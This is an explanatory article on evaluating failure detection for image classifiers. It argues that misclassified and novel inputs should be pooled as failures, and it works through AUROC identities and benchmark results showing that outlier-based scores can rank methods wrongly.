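# Evaluating failure detection when misclassified and novel inputs both count as failures

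## How a classifier rejects inputs, and the kinds of input it should reject

Failure detection is the task of telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones during use, when the correct answer isn't yet known. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to a species or a chest X-ray to a diagnosis. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, including those it handles badly and those that belong to none of its classes. Where people act on the output, as in medicine or driving, engineers often add a filter that withholds doubtful predictions and passes the input to a person or a back-up system. It is hard to measure how well such a filter works because the inputs it should catch are of different kinds.

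### The reject option

A classifier with a reject option has three parts: the classifier itself, which labels each input; a function that gives each prediction a confidence score; and a threshold set by the operator. The system accepts predictions whose scores reach the threshold and rejects the rest. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) states the rule in this form and allows any scoring function with a continuous output. The paper introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that recurs throughout this subject, and illustrates the problem with an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs into "ape" and "bear", which is also the example used here.

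The rule uses only the order of the scores. A score that ranges from −40 to 3 works as well as a probability, since the operator can put the threshold anywhere. A higher threshold usually leaves fewer errors among the accepted predictions, but it also rejects more correct predictions. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the common way to show this trade-off, which is to plot the error rate against the share of rejected inputs.

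### Correct, misclassified, shifted and novel inputs

Most photographs that reach the ape-versus-bear classifier will resemble its training data. It will label most of these correctly, and the system should accept the ones it gets right. Misclassified inputs are photographs that do show an ape or a bear but that the classifier labels wrongly. Jaeger and colleagues list several causes, including images with too little evidence of the animal and a model that fits its training data poorly.

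A shifted input also belongs to a known class, but it looks different from the training data. The cause may be image corruption such as noise, a new source such as another hospital's scanner, or a new subtype of the class. Two photographs in the FD-Shifts illustration, for example, show apes of breeds missing from the training set. An input counts as shifted regardless of whether the classifier labels it correctly, so this kind overlaps with the others. The classifier may label an unfamiliar ape correctly, in which case rejecting the image discards a correct prediction.

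A novel input belongs to none of the training classes. The illustration has two, a meerkat and a house number. The classifier can only output "ape" or "bear", so either label would be wrong and it should always reject them. Researchers call the meerkat "near" and the house number "far", because the meerkat is at least an animal. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) give the example of a lion-versus-tiger classifier, for which a leopard is near and an automobile is far. Their benchmark counts a new class as near if it shares a broader category with at least one training class.

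There are thus two different reasons to reject an input, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* explains that ambiguity rejection applies when the label itself is ambiguous, and novelty rejection when the input lies in a region with little or no training data. A dark shape that could be either animal should be rejected as ambiguous, and a sharp portrait of a meerkat as novel. A single score won't necessarily identify both kinds of input.

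### Coverage and AUROC

Suppose the system receives six photographs and produces these predictions and scores.

| Photograph | Kind of input | Prediction | Outcome | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee in plain view | Like the training data | Ape | Right | 0.95 |
| Brown bear in plain view | Like the training data | Bear | Right | 0.90 |
| Bear seen from behind | Misclassified | Ape | Wrong | 0.70 |
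| Bear in fog | Shifted | Bear | Right | 0.60 |
| Meerkat | Novel | Bear | Wrong | 0.60 |
| Ape of an unfamiliar species | Shifted and misclassified | Bear | Wrong | 0.55 |

Coverage is the share of test inputs whose predictions the system accepts at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, it accepts the three highest-scoring inputs, so coverage is 3/6, or 0.5. One of them, the bear seen from behind, is misclassified, so accepting it is a silent failure. Raising the threshold to 0.80 rejects it and cuts coverage to 2/6. The foggy bear and the meerkat have the same score, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other.

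Coverage describes one threshold, while the AUROC describes the whole ranking for any two groups of inputs. It is the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, with ties counted as one half. If the first group is the three right predictions and the second is the three wrong ones, there are nine pairs. The chimpanzee and the brown bear each score higher than all three wrong predictions, which adds 6 to the total. The foggy bear scores higher than the unfamiliar ape, the same as the meerkat and lower than the bear seen from behind, which adds 1.5. The AUROC is therefore 7.5/9, or about 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

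The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of one group above the threshold against the share of the other group above it, as the threshold moves. The area under the curve equals the probability just defined. The measure is commonly used. For example, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies it, with the same rule for ties, to the right and wrong decisions of an X-ray classifier.

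An AUROC means little unless we know which two groups it compares. If the five photographs of apes and bears form one group and the meerkat forms the other, the AUROC becomes 3.5/5, or 0.70, even though the system and its six scores are unchanged.

### Where confidence scores come from

Most of the scores in this field start from the logits, the raw numbers that a neural network computes for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits are 4 for ape and 1 for bear, the probability of "ape" is 0.95. Logits of 14 and 11 also give 0.95, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Several of the scores below are designed to keep the magnitude that softmax discards.

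- The softmax baseline is the classifier's highest class probability, 0.95 in both of these cases.
- The maximum logit is the largest raw output, here 4 or 14. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where similar classes share out the probability and a perfectly familiar image can end up with a low softmax score.
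- The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, about 4.05 or 14.05 here. Strictly this is the negative energy: a high energy suggests a novel input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show a familiar image and a house number with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.
- Predictive entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes, and its negative serves as the confidence score. With two classes it ranks inputs exactly as the softmax baseline does. With three, it separates 0.5, 0.5, 0 from the more scattered 0.5, 0.25, 0.25.
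- Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, each time with a random part of it switched off, and averages the predictions before computing a score. It rests on Gal and Ghahramani (2015), *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The FD-Shifts study used 50 runs per input.
- ConfidNet is a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier gives a bear 0.8 for "ape" and 0.2 for "bear", the softmax baseline is 0.8 but ConfidNet's target is 0.2. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, designed it because the highest probability tends to be high for errors too.
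- DeepGamblers adds an "abstain" output and trains the network as if it were betting on a horse race with the option of keeping some of the money. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, use the abstain output as the rejection score, so a low value means high confidence. A different rule appears in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025): accept when the highest class probability, multiplied by the payoff for a winning bet, exceeds the abstain output.
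- The Mahalanobis score ignores the final probabilities and looks at the network's internal features. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary together, and takes the negative of that distance. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) sets out the calculation.

Some of these scores need only a trained classifier. Others, such as DeepGamblers, change how the classifier learns, so they can change which inputs it misclassifies. This makes the scores harder to compare.

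### How one problem became four fields

The reject option is much older than deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Its direct descendant is selective classification, which studies the trade-off between coverage and the error rate among accepted predictions. In an earlier paper, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the same two researchers brought the idea to deep networks. Their method lets the user name a tolerable error rate and finds a threshold that meets it with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it guaranteed a 2% error rate with probability 99.9%, at a coverage of almost 60%. (An error there meant that the true class was missing from the classifier's top five guesses.)

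Two other fields, misclassification detection and out-of-distribution detection, both began with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). In it, Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a score can reveal that a classifier has mislabelled an input, and whether a score can reveal that an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

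Hendrycks and Gimpel used the softmax baseline to detect both misclassified and novel inputs, but they tested the two separately. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 93% between right and wrong predictions and 95% between CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of scenes from another collection. The gap was larger for a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, which reached 89% on its own errors but only 75% on messages from five topics held out of training. The same score could therefore be good at detecting one kind of input and mediocre at detecting the other, which readers could see only by comparing two tables.

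Later researchers mostly tested for only one kind of failure. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers studying misclassification detection assume that every test input comes from the training distribution, so they need only one dataset. Those studying out-of-distribution detection typically add a second dataset that looks nothing like the first, such as images of house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the related field of open-set recognition, researchers sometimes use new classes that resemble the known ones. When Kim and colleagues ran methods from these areas on common benchmarks, the methods that detected misclassified inputs well did not detect novel inputs well, and some popular methods for detecting novel inputs made the detection of misclassified inputs worse.

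The fourth field, predictive uncertainty quantification, includes methods such as Monte Carlo dropout and aims for probabilities that match how often predictions are right. Its usual measures combine ranking, which is whether right predictions score higher than wrong ones, with calibration, which is whether, for example, predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A filter with a threshold needs only the ranking. These measures also work only on class probabilities, so they can't evaluate scores such as the Mahalanobis distance.

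Papers in all four fields state much the same aim, to stop classifiers from failing silently. Jaeger and colleagues argue from this shared aim that the methods should be compared in one test, which had not happened. ConfidNet and DeepGamblers both came out in 2019 and both learn a confidence score from labelled training data, yet according to Jaeger and colleagues nobody had compared them before FD-Shifts. The largest gap was in testing on shifted inputs, which each field left out almost entirely, apart from a handful of studies. This is hard to defend, because a new camera or a new hospital is among the most common changes after a classifier's release.

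Researchers still often study misclassified and novel inputs separately, despite the criticism. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) borrows the energy score and the maximum logit for comparison, but tests every method on known classes only. That is reasonable for a paper about misclassified inputs, but it doesn't show how the method would handle novel ones. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, find that most work still treats the two problems as independent, and they give an example of why this matters. They trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, once in the standard way and once with a technique that mixes training images. The standard network did better on known classes by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate of accepted predictions over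 all levels of coverage. The network trained on mixed images was better at rejecting handwritten digits, which were novel to both.

Someone who has to install one of the two cannot choose from those results, because in use the same filter will receive misclassified, shifted and novel inputs mixed together. An evaluator therefore needs a way to give a system one fair score across all of them.

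## Deciding what counts as a failure

To score a filter, an evaluator needs a rule for which test inputs it should accept and which it should reject. Researchers use two rules. The failure label is 1 if the classifier's prediction is wrong, for whatever reason, and 0 if it is right. The outlier label is 1 if the input comes from outside the training distribution, whether or not the prediction is right.

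### The failure label and the outlier label

Jaeger and colleagues define the failure label by comparing the true class *y* with the predicted class *ŷ*, the one with the highest probability:

failure label = 1 if *ŷ* ≠ *y*, and 0 if *ŷ* = *y*

The failure label depends on both the input and the classifier, so retraining the classifier can change it. The outlier label depends only on where the input came from, so it is the same for every classifier. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some authors count only inputs from entirely new classes as outliers, while others include changes of style, context or domain. The table gives both versions of the outlier label for the ape-versus-bear classifier.

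| Kind of input | Example | Failure label | Outlier label if any shift counts | Outlier label if only new classes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data, labelled correctly | Chimpanzee in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misclassified | Bear seen from behind | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted, labelled correctly | Bear in fog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted and misclassified | Ape of an unfamiliar species | 1 | 1 | 0 |
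| Novel | Meerkat | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither version matches the failure label. Both miss the bear seen from behind. The broad version also marks the foggy bear for rejection although its predicted label is right, and the narrow version marks the unfamiliar ape for acceptance although its predicted label is wrong.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, consider a filter that follows the broad outlier label perfectly. It would reject valid predictions such as the foggy bear, making the system less available, and accept errors on familiar-looking inputs, making it less safe. They call the inputs that a classifier labels correctly its "scope", and argue that a filter should reject everything outside that scope.

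They also show how hard it is to say where the training distribution ends. They brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and measured a trained network's accuracy, which was 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. An evaluator using the broad outlier label, unlike one using the failure label, has to pick a factor at which the photographs become outliers. These figures give no basis for choosing one, and at a factor of 2 the network still classifies four photographs in five correctly.

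Whether a prediction counts as a failure depends on the class labels, which are sometimes doubtful. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their brightest photographs still shows a dog. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. If the dataset records only one of these objects, a prediction that names another counts as a failure.

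The failure label for a novel input is always 1, because the true class is not among the classifier's outputs, so *ŷ* can never equal *y*. The evaluator doesn't need to know the true class, because any class outside the training list gives the same label. This makes novel inputs easy to add to a test set, as long as none of them contains a known class.

### From two tasks to one definition

Kim and colleagues proposed a pooled definition in 2021 and called the task "unknown detection". Inputs that the classifier labels correctly are known, while misclassified inputs and both near and far novel inputs are unknown. They stress that "unknown" describes a sample and not a class, so a lion is unknown to a lion-versus-tiger classifier that labels it "tiger". They pool these failures because a system can prompt a person to step in for a mislabelled lion just as it does for a leopard or a car. Their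 benchmark has no separate category for shifted inputs.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, keep this grouping and weigh errors by the harm they do. They argue that detecting novel inputs matters because accepting a prediction on one does harm. Accepting a misclassified input does harm too, so the filter has to separate correct predictions from both. Telling misclassified and novel inputs apart doesn't help, because the filter should reject both.

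The costs need not be equal. Xia and Bouganis assign each accepted input a loss that depends on a number β between 0 and 1:

- 0 if the input comes from a known class and the prediction is right
- β if the input comes from a known class and the prediction is wrong
- 1 − β if the input is novel

The selective risk is then the average loss over the accepted inputs. One parameter is enough because only the relative sizes of the losses matter when comparing filters. Suppose two filters each accept 100 inputs, ten of which are failures.

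| | Misclassified inputs accepted | Novel inputs accepted | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.5 | Risk at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 8 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Filter B | 3 | 7 | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.038 |

At β = 0.2, the risk weights an accepted novel input four times as heavily as an accepted misclassified one, and filter A is better. At β = 0.8, the ranking of the filters reverses. At β = 0.5, every accepted failure has a weight of one half, so the risk is half the ordinary error rate and gives the same ranking of filters as the failure label.

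At β = 0, misclassified inputs carry no penalty, and the risk is the share of novel inputs among those accepted. This is equivalent to testing with the narrow outlier label, which therefore assumes that errors on known classes don't matter. At β = 1, novel inputs carry no penalty, but the risk still differs from the ordinary test on known classes because each accepted novel input counts in the average and dilutes it. A filter would therefore lower its risk by accepting more novel inputs.

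FD-Shifts extends the pooled definition to shifted inputs. Jaeger and colleagues identify faults in earlier evaluations and use them to derive three requirements for a sound evaluation.

1. The evaluation should use a single standard score that works for any confidence score and takes account of its effect on the classifier. Otherwise a method that changes the classifier, as DeepGamblers does, could do well by causing extra errors that are easy to detect.
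2. The test should cover a varied and realistic set of causes of failure. For shifted inputs, researchers who measure a classifier's accuracy had already built many suitable test sets.
3. If there is a classifier whose errors the filter should catch, the evaluation should use the failure label and not a substitute such as the outlier label.

Jaeger and colleagues pool both kinds of failure in their benchmark, except when they report results on novel inputs. There they remove misclassified inputs from known classes because, they argue, these would dilute the focus on new classes. The test then measures how well the filter separates correct predictions from novel inputs. This is fair to the filter, since it no longer rewards accepting errors, but it doesn't measure how well the filter handles both kinds of failure at once.

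In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Averly and Chao arrived at the same rule through work on outlier detection. They label each input +1 if the classifier is right and −1 if it is wrong, which is the failure label with different numbers, and call this definition "model-specific". Its main use is deciding how to handle shifted inputs, which some earlier frameworks always reject and others always accept. They show that each policy follows from their rule under an extreme assumption. Rejecting every shifted input is correct if the classifier is always right on inputs like its training data and always wrong on shifted ones, while accepting them all is correct if it is always right on both. Real classifiers fall in between, so the rule may accept a foggy photograph for a robust classifier and reject the same photograph for a weak one.

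Averly and Chao set the threshold so that the filter accepts 95% of the correctly classified inputs that resemble the training data, then report separately how many misclassified inputs and how many novel inputs it accepts. They use another measure for shifted inputs. An evaluator can therefore count both misclassified and novel inputs as failures and still show which kind a filter misses.

### Objections to pooling

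The failure label requires a classifier whose predictions can be right or wrong. Software that watches a machine for unusual vibrations may have no classes to assign, in which case the outlier label is the natural one. Jaeger and colleagues accept this, and their third requirement applies only where a classifier exists. They object to papers that use a classifier and give detecting its errors as their purpose, but then test something else. The cost parameter β doesn't help in the vibration case because it sets the penalty for wrong predictions.

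A similar difficulty arises where the designers have fixed the conditions in which a system may operate. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study software that finds the runway in landing images. They distinguish three kinds of monitor: one checks that the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, one looks for inputs unlike the training data, and one looks for signs that the model itself is failing. The model may still find the runway correctly in an image taken outside the specified conditions. Rejecting that image then counts as a mistake under the failure label, even though an operator bound by the specification may require the rejection. Changing β doesn't capture that requirement either, because no value of β penalizes accepting a correct prediction.

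Dario and colleagues want to keep the three monitors separate because they complement one another. But they also say the overall aim is to reject incorrect predictions, and they want common safety measures for comparing monitors. Their argument is therefore mostly about how to build a monitoring system, and it is compatible with a pooled test of the whole system.

Another objection is that ambiguous and novel inputs may need different handling after rejection. If an image is ambiguous, a second opinion may settle it. If many rejected images show meerkats, someone may need to collect photographs and add a class. A filter's single score shows only that confidence is low, not which of the two is the cause. Xia and Bouganis are right that the filter need not tell them apart when all rejected inputs go to the same person. But when the two kinds must go to different places, a filter can score perfectly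 on the pooled test and still be no use for sorting them. Changing β doesn't help, because β sets the penalty for accepting an input and the sorting happens after rejection.

Li, Sha and colleagues use two scores, each with its own threshold. They use the first to decide whether an input belongs to a known class and the second to decide whether to trust the predicted label, so an operator can see which test an input failed. They also argue that a single score can hardly do both jobs well. In their evaluation, however, they pool accepted misclassified inputs and accepted novel inputs as "false accepts".

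In principle, one number is enough to decide whether to accept or reject an input. The expected loss from accepting it is β times the probability that it is misclassified plus (1 − β) times the probability that it is novel. If the evaluator knew both probabilities, rejecting inputs in order of this sum, highest first, would give the lowest possible risk at every coverage. But nobody knows these probabilities, and the common confidence scores were not designed to estimate the sum. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and Menon (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show formally that reusing a score from either field can be inadequate for the joint task. Li, Sha and colleagues may well be right about the scores available today, but the remedy is to build better filters rather than change the test.

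The parameter β addresses the objection that the two kinds of failure are not equally serious. If a hospital considers it four times worse to accept a scan showing an unlisted disease than to confuse two listed ones, it sets β to 0.2. This weighting is still coarse, because it treats all errors on known classes as equally serious, so missing a cancer counts no more than a false alarm, and a near novel input counts as much as a far one. It also has no separate weight for errors on shifted inputs, although an evaluator could reasonably give them β, since they belong to known classes. Because the choice of β can reverse a ranking, as it did for filters A and B, the evaluator should fix it before seeing the results. Xia and Bouganis note that the user can choose β freely but has no control over the share of novel inputs, which also affects the ranking.

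### Outlier detection as a test of uncertainty

Many researchers instead use the outlier label to judge how well a model estimates its own uncertainty. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. A dark shape that might be an ape or a bear is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, while an animal unlike anything in the training set seems a clear example of epistemic uncertainty.

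*probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, reports that outlier detection has become a standard task in evaluating uncertainty, mostly as a stand-in for the quality of epistemic estimates. It explains that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance, so a good epistemic estimate should be higher for such inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends model uncertainty as the "premier method" for detecting outliers, because it directly measures what the model knows about a prediction.

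Li, Lu and colleagues reject the connection. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not about whether the input comes from another distribution. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from either, so it may confidently label a dog a truck. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its internal features for dogs largely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 ImageNet models, logit-based scores accepted an average of more than 60% of novel images at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones.

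The opposite error also occurs with ImageNet photographs that have several possible labels. These have high uncertainty although they come from the training distribution, and logit-based scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Ranking one of these photographs below a novel image is always a mistake under the outlier label, but under the failure label it is a mistake only if the classifier got the photograph right. The confidently mislabelled dog is a failure under either label, and pooling does not make it easier to catch.

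Li, Lu and colleagues also argue against epistemic uncertainty in particular. With unlimited training data, a model would become certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but novel inputs would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, they trained only the last layer of a network, using a method that tracks uncertainty about that layer's parameters. The network became worse at detecting novel inputs as they added training data. The argument depends on enough data fully determining the parameters. A flexible network may have many parameter settings that give the same predictions on the training distribution but different predictions elsewhere, so the conclusion is more secure for simple models like the one they tested.

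Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, conclude that one measure of uncertainty can't serve both purposes. Mutual information, which is high when plausible versions of the model disagree, worked best for outlier detection in their tests. For deciding which predictions to withhold, they find that the measure should match the loss the user cares about. If that loss is the error rate, the matching measure is one minus the highest class probability after averaging the probabilities over these versions, which is close to the softmax baseline. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) does not use outlier detection as evidence about epistemic uncertainty and instead recommends selective classification, whose results have a clear practical meaning. It still reports outlier results for readers who want them.

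Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They take epistemic uncertainty to mean regret, the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. Measuring regret requires knowing how ambiguous each image is, so they used CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each identified regret, and again by how well each detected outliers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near novel inputs and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these low correlations, since the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. The regret and outlier rankings agreed more closely under other loss functions and on a set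 of face photographs, where the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47.

The ranking by selective prediction, which uses the model's whole expected loss, correlated with the regret ranking at 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the inputs with the highest loss also have the highest regret on most of their datasets. The correlation fell to 0.25 on one set of tree photographs, where the networks had learned from the full spread of human labels. Selective prediction is therefore not a general test of epistemic uncertainty either, though it still tests a filter directly.

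Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should name the decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. A filter is used to decide whether to accept a prediction, and the failure label fits that decision. Choosing which inputs to label for the next round of training is a different decision, and the experiments give no reason to expect a good filter to be good at it. On the datasets where they could test this, even the true regret was generally a worse guide to which images to label than standard uncertainty scores. An operator who hopes to build new classes from rejected inputs would need to test that use separately.

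## Why separate AUROC figures rank methods wrongly

For most confidence scores, an evaluator can find the two AUROC figures that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported, but seldom one that pools both kinds of failure. The first compares correct predictions with misclassified inputs, using known classes only. The second, the outlier AUROC, compares all inputs from known classes with novel ones. Neither ranks methods reliably. The outlier AUROC rises when a score assigns higher confidence to wrong answers, and both figures can improve or worsen because the classifier changed, even if the score is no better at ranking inputs.

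### Two identities

Every test input falls into one of three groups: correct, misclassified or novel. A shifted input is correct or misclassified, depending on its predicted label. Let P(correct > novel) be the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random novel input, with ties counted as one half, and likewise for the other pairs of groups.

To get the outlier AUROC, draw one input at random from the known classes and one from the novel inputs. The AUROC is the probability that the first scores higher. The first input is correct with a probability equal to the classifier's accuracy on known classes, and otherwise it is misclassified. Splitting the two cases gives:

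outlier AUROC = accuracy × P(correct > novel) + (1 − accuracy) × P(misclassified > novel)

For the failure AUROC on a pooled test set, draw one correct prediction and one failure. If *w* is the share of failures that are misclassified, and the rest are novel, then:

failure AUROC = *w* × P(correct > misclassified) + (1 − *w*) × P(correct > novel)

Xia and Bouganis also describe the pooled figure as a weighted average of two AUROCs, with weights that depend on the share of novel inputs.

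Both identities are exact, and they hold for the six photographs in the ape-versus-bear example, where three predictions were correct, two inputs were misclassified and one was novel. Counting pairs gives 5/6 for correct over misclassified, 2.5/3 for correct over novel and 1/2 for misclassified over novel. The outlier AUROC is then 3/5 × 2.5/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.70, and the failure AUROC is 2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 2.5/3 = 0.83, the same values as before.

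Each figure has two terms, and they share only P(correct > novel). Suppose the score of the unfamiliar ape, which the classifier calls a bear, rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The outlier AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.90 because the ape now outscores the meerkat. The failure AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.72 because the ape now also outscores the foggy bear, which is labeled correctly. The only change in the system is that it is more likely to accept a wrong answer. In general, raising only the scores of misclassified inputs can never lower the outlier AUROC or raise the failure AUROC.

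The first identity doesn't include P(correct > misclassified). *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the outlier AUROC therefore doesn't penalize a method for giving correct and misclassified inputs the same confidence. The paper studies classifiers that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. One version gave much lower confidence to inputs it misclassified, as it should, but their confidence then overlapped with that of the novel inputs, which lowers the outlier AUROC.

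Even the best possible outlier score has the same gap. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the outlier AUROC is highest for a score based on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is under the novel distribution than under the training distribution. That ratio doesn't depend on the classifier, so two photographs that are equally typical of the training data get the same score even if the classifier mislabels one of them.

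### Two methods in opposite order

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 inputs from known classes and 200 novel inputs. A classifier labels 800 of the known-class inputs correctly and 200 wrongly. Two confidence scores for this classifier give the following results.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| P(correct > misclassified) | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| P(correct > novel) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(misclassified > novel) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
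| Outlier AUROC | 0.828 | 0.876 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The outlier AUROC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.828 for method A and 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.876 for method B. Half of the failures are misclassified inputs and half are novel, so the failure AUROC is the plain average of the first two rows, which is 0.89 for A and 0.80 for B.

The two methods separate correct predictions from novel inputs equally well. B's outlier AUROC is higher only because B ranks misclassified inputs above novel ones, which doesn't help a filter that should reject both.

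Choosing the wrong method can lead to many more silent failures. Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold to accept 90% of the correct predictions. Both methods then accept about 60 of the 200 novel inputs. Method A also accepts about 70 misclassified inputs, and method B about 142. In total, A produces about 130 silent failures, while B produces about 202 despite its better outlier AUROC.

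The outlier AUROC is more misleading when the classifier is less accurate. B's lead is (1 − accuracy) × 0.24, which is 0.048 here but would be 0.012 at 95% accuracy and 0.096 at 60%. The problem therefore matters little for a good CIFAR-10 classifier but a great deal on harder datasets or shifted inputs, where accuracy is lower.

### Energy against the softmax baseline

Xia and Bouganis found this pattern when they compared the energy score with the softmax baseline. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, five times on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The networks mislabelled 19% of the test images. One set of novel inputs came from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. Both scores used the same trained networks, so both were tested on the same failures.

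| | Softmax baseline | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, correct against misclassified | 90.41% | 82.05% |
| AUROC, correct against iNaturalist | 94.23% | 94.13% |
| Misclassified inputs accepted | 52.13% | 69.79% |
| iNaturalist images accepted | 33.21% | 31.70% |

The last two rows apply at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

Energy did better than softmax in the usual outlier test on these images, but the table shows that it separated correct predictions from iNaturalist images no better than softmax did. By the first identity, the gain must come from ranking misclassified inputs above novel ones. Xia and Bouganis reach the same conclusion from their curves, which show that energy moves misclassified inputs closer to the correct ones. Softmax scores worse in the outlier test because it mixes some known inputs with the novel ones, but the classifier gets most of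 those known inputs wrong anyway.

For example, if a photograph has logits of 10 for "ape" and 10 for "bear", the classifier is undecided and the softmax score is 0.5, but the energy score is about 10.7. The earlier photograph, with logits of 4 and 1, has a softmax score of 0.95 but an energy score of only 4.05. Energy therefore ranks the undecided prediction above the clear one. Xia and Bouganis expect a similar problem with any score that departs from the softmax probabilities, because training fits those probabilities to how likely each label is.

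iNaturalist is only one source of novel inputs. Averaged over all nine that Xia and Bouganis used, energy was slightly better than softmax at separating correct predictions from novel inputs, at 92.06% against 91.00%. It gained most on far novel images, such as slides of colorectal tissue, and lost on a set of new classes chosen to resemble the known ones. So energy does carry some information about novelty that softmax lacks. On average, though, that was a gain of about one point against a loss of more than eight on misclassified inputs.

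### The same reversal on ImageNet

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found the same effect on a larger scale in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). They tested nine scores on 13 networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The novel inputs came from ImageNet-OOD, the paper's new dataset of 31,807 images from 637 other classes, and from OpenImage-O, an existing dataset. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the scores. ViM combines energy with a measure of how unusual an input's features are, and ASH-B alters the network's internal features before computing a score.

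| Score | Outlier AUROC, ImageNet-OOD | Failure AUROC, ImageNet-OOD | Outlier AUROC, OpenImage-O | Failure AUROC, OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 79.8% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 81.0% | 90.1% | 88.3% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B has the highest outlier AUROC of the nine scores and the softmax baseline ranks sixth. By failure AUROC, softmax ranks first and ASH-B sixth. Softmax also has the highest failure AUROC in the other comparisons that Yang and colleagues ran, which included corrupted images, drawings and other shifted inputs.

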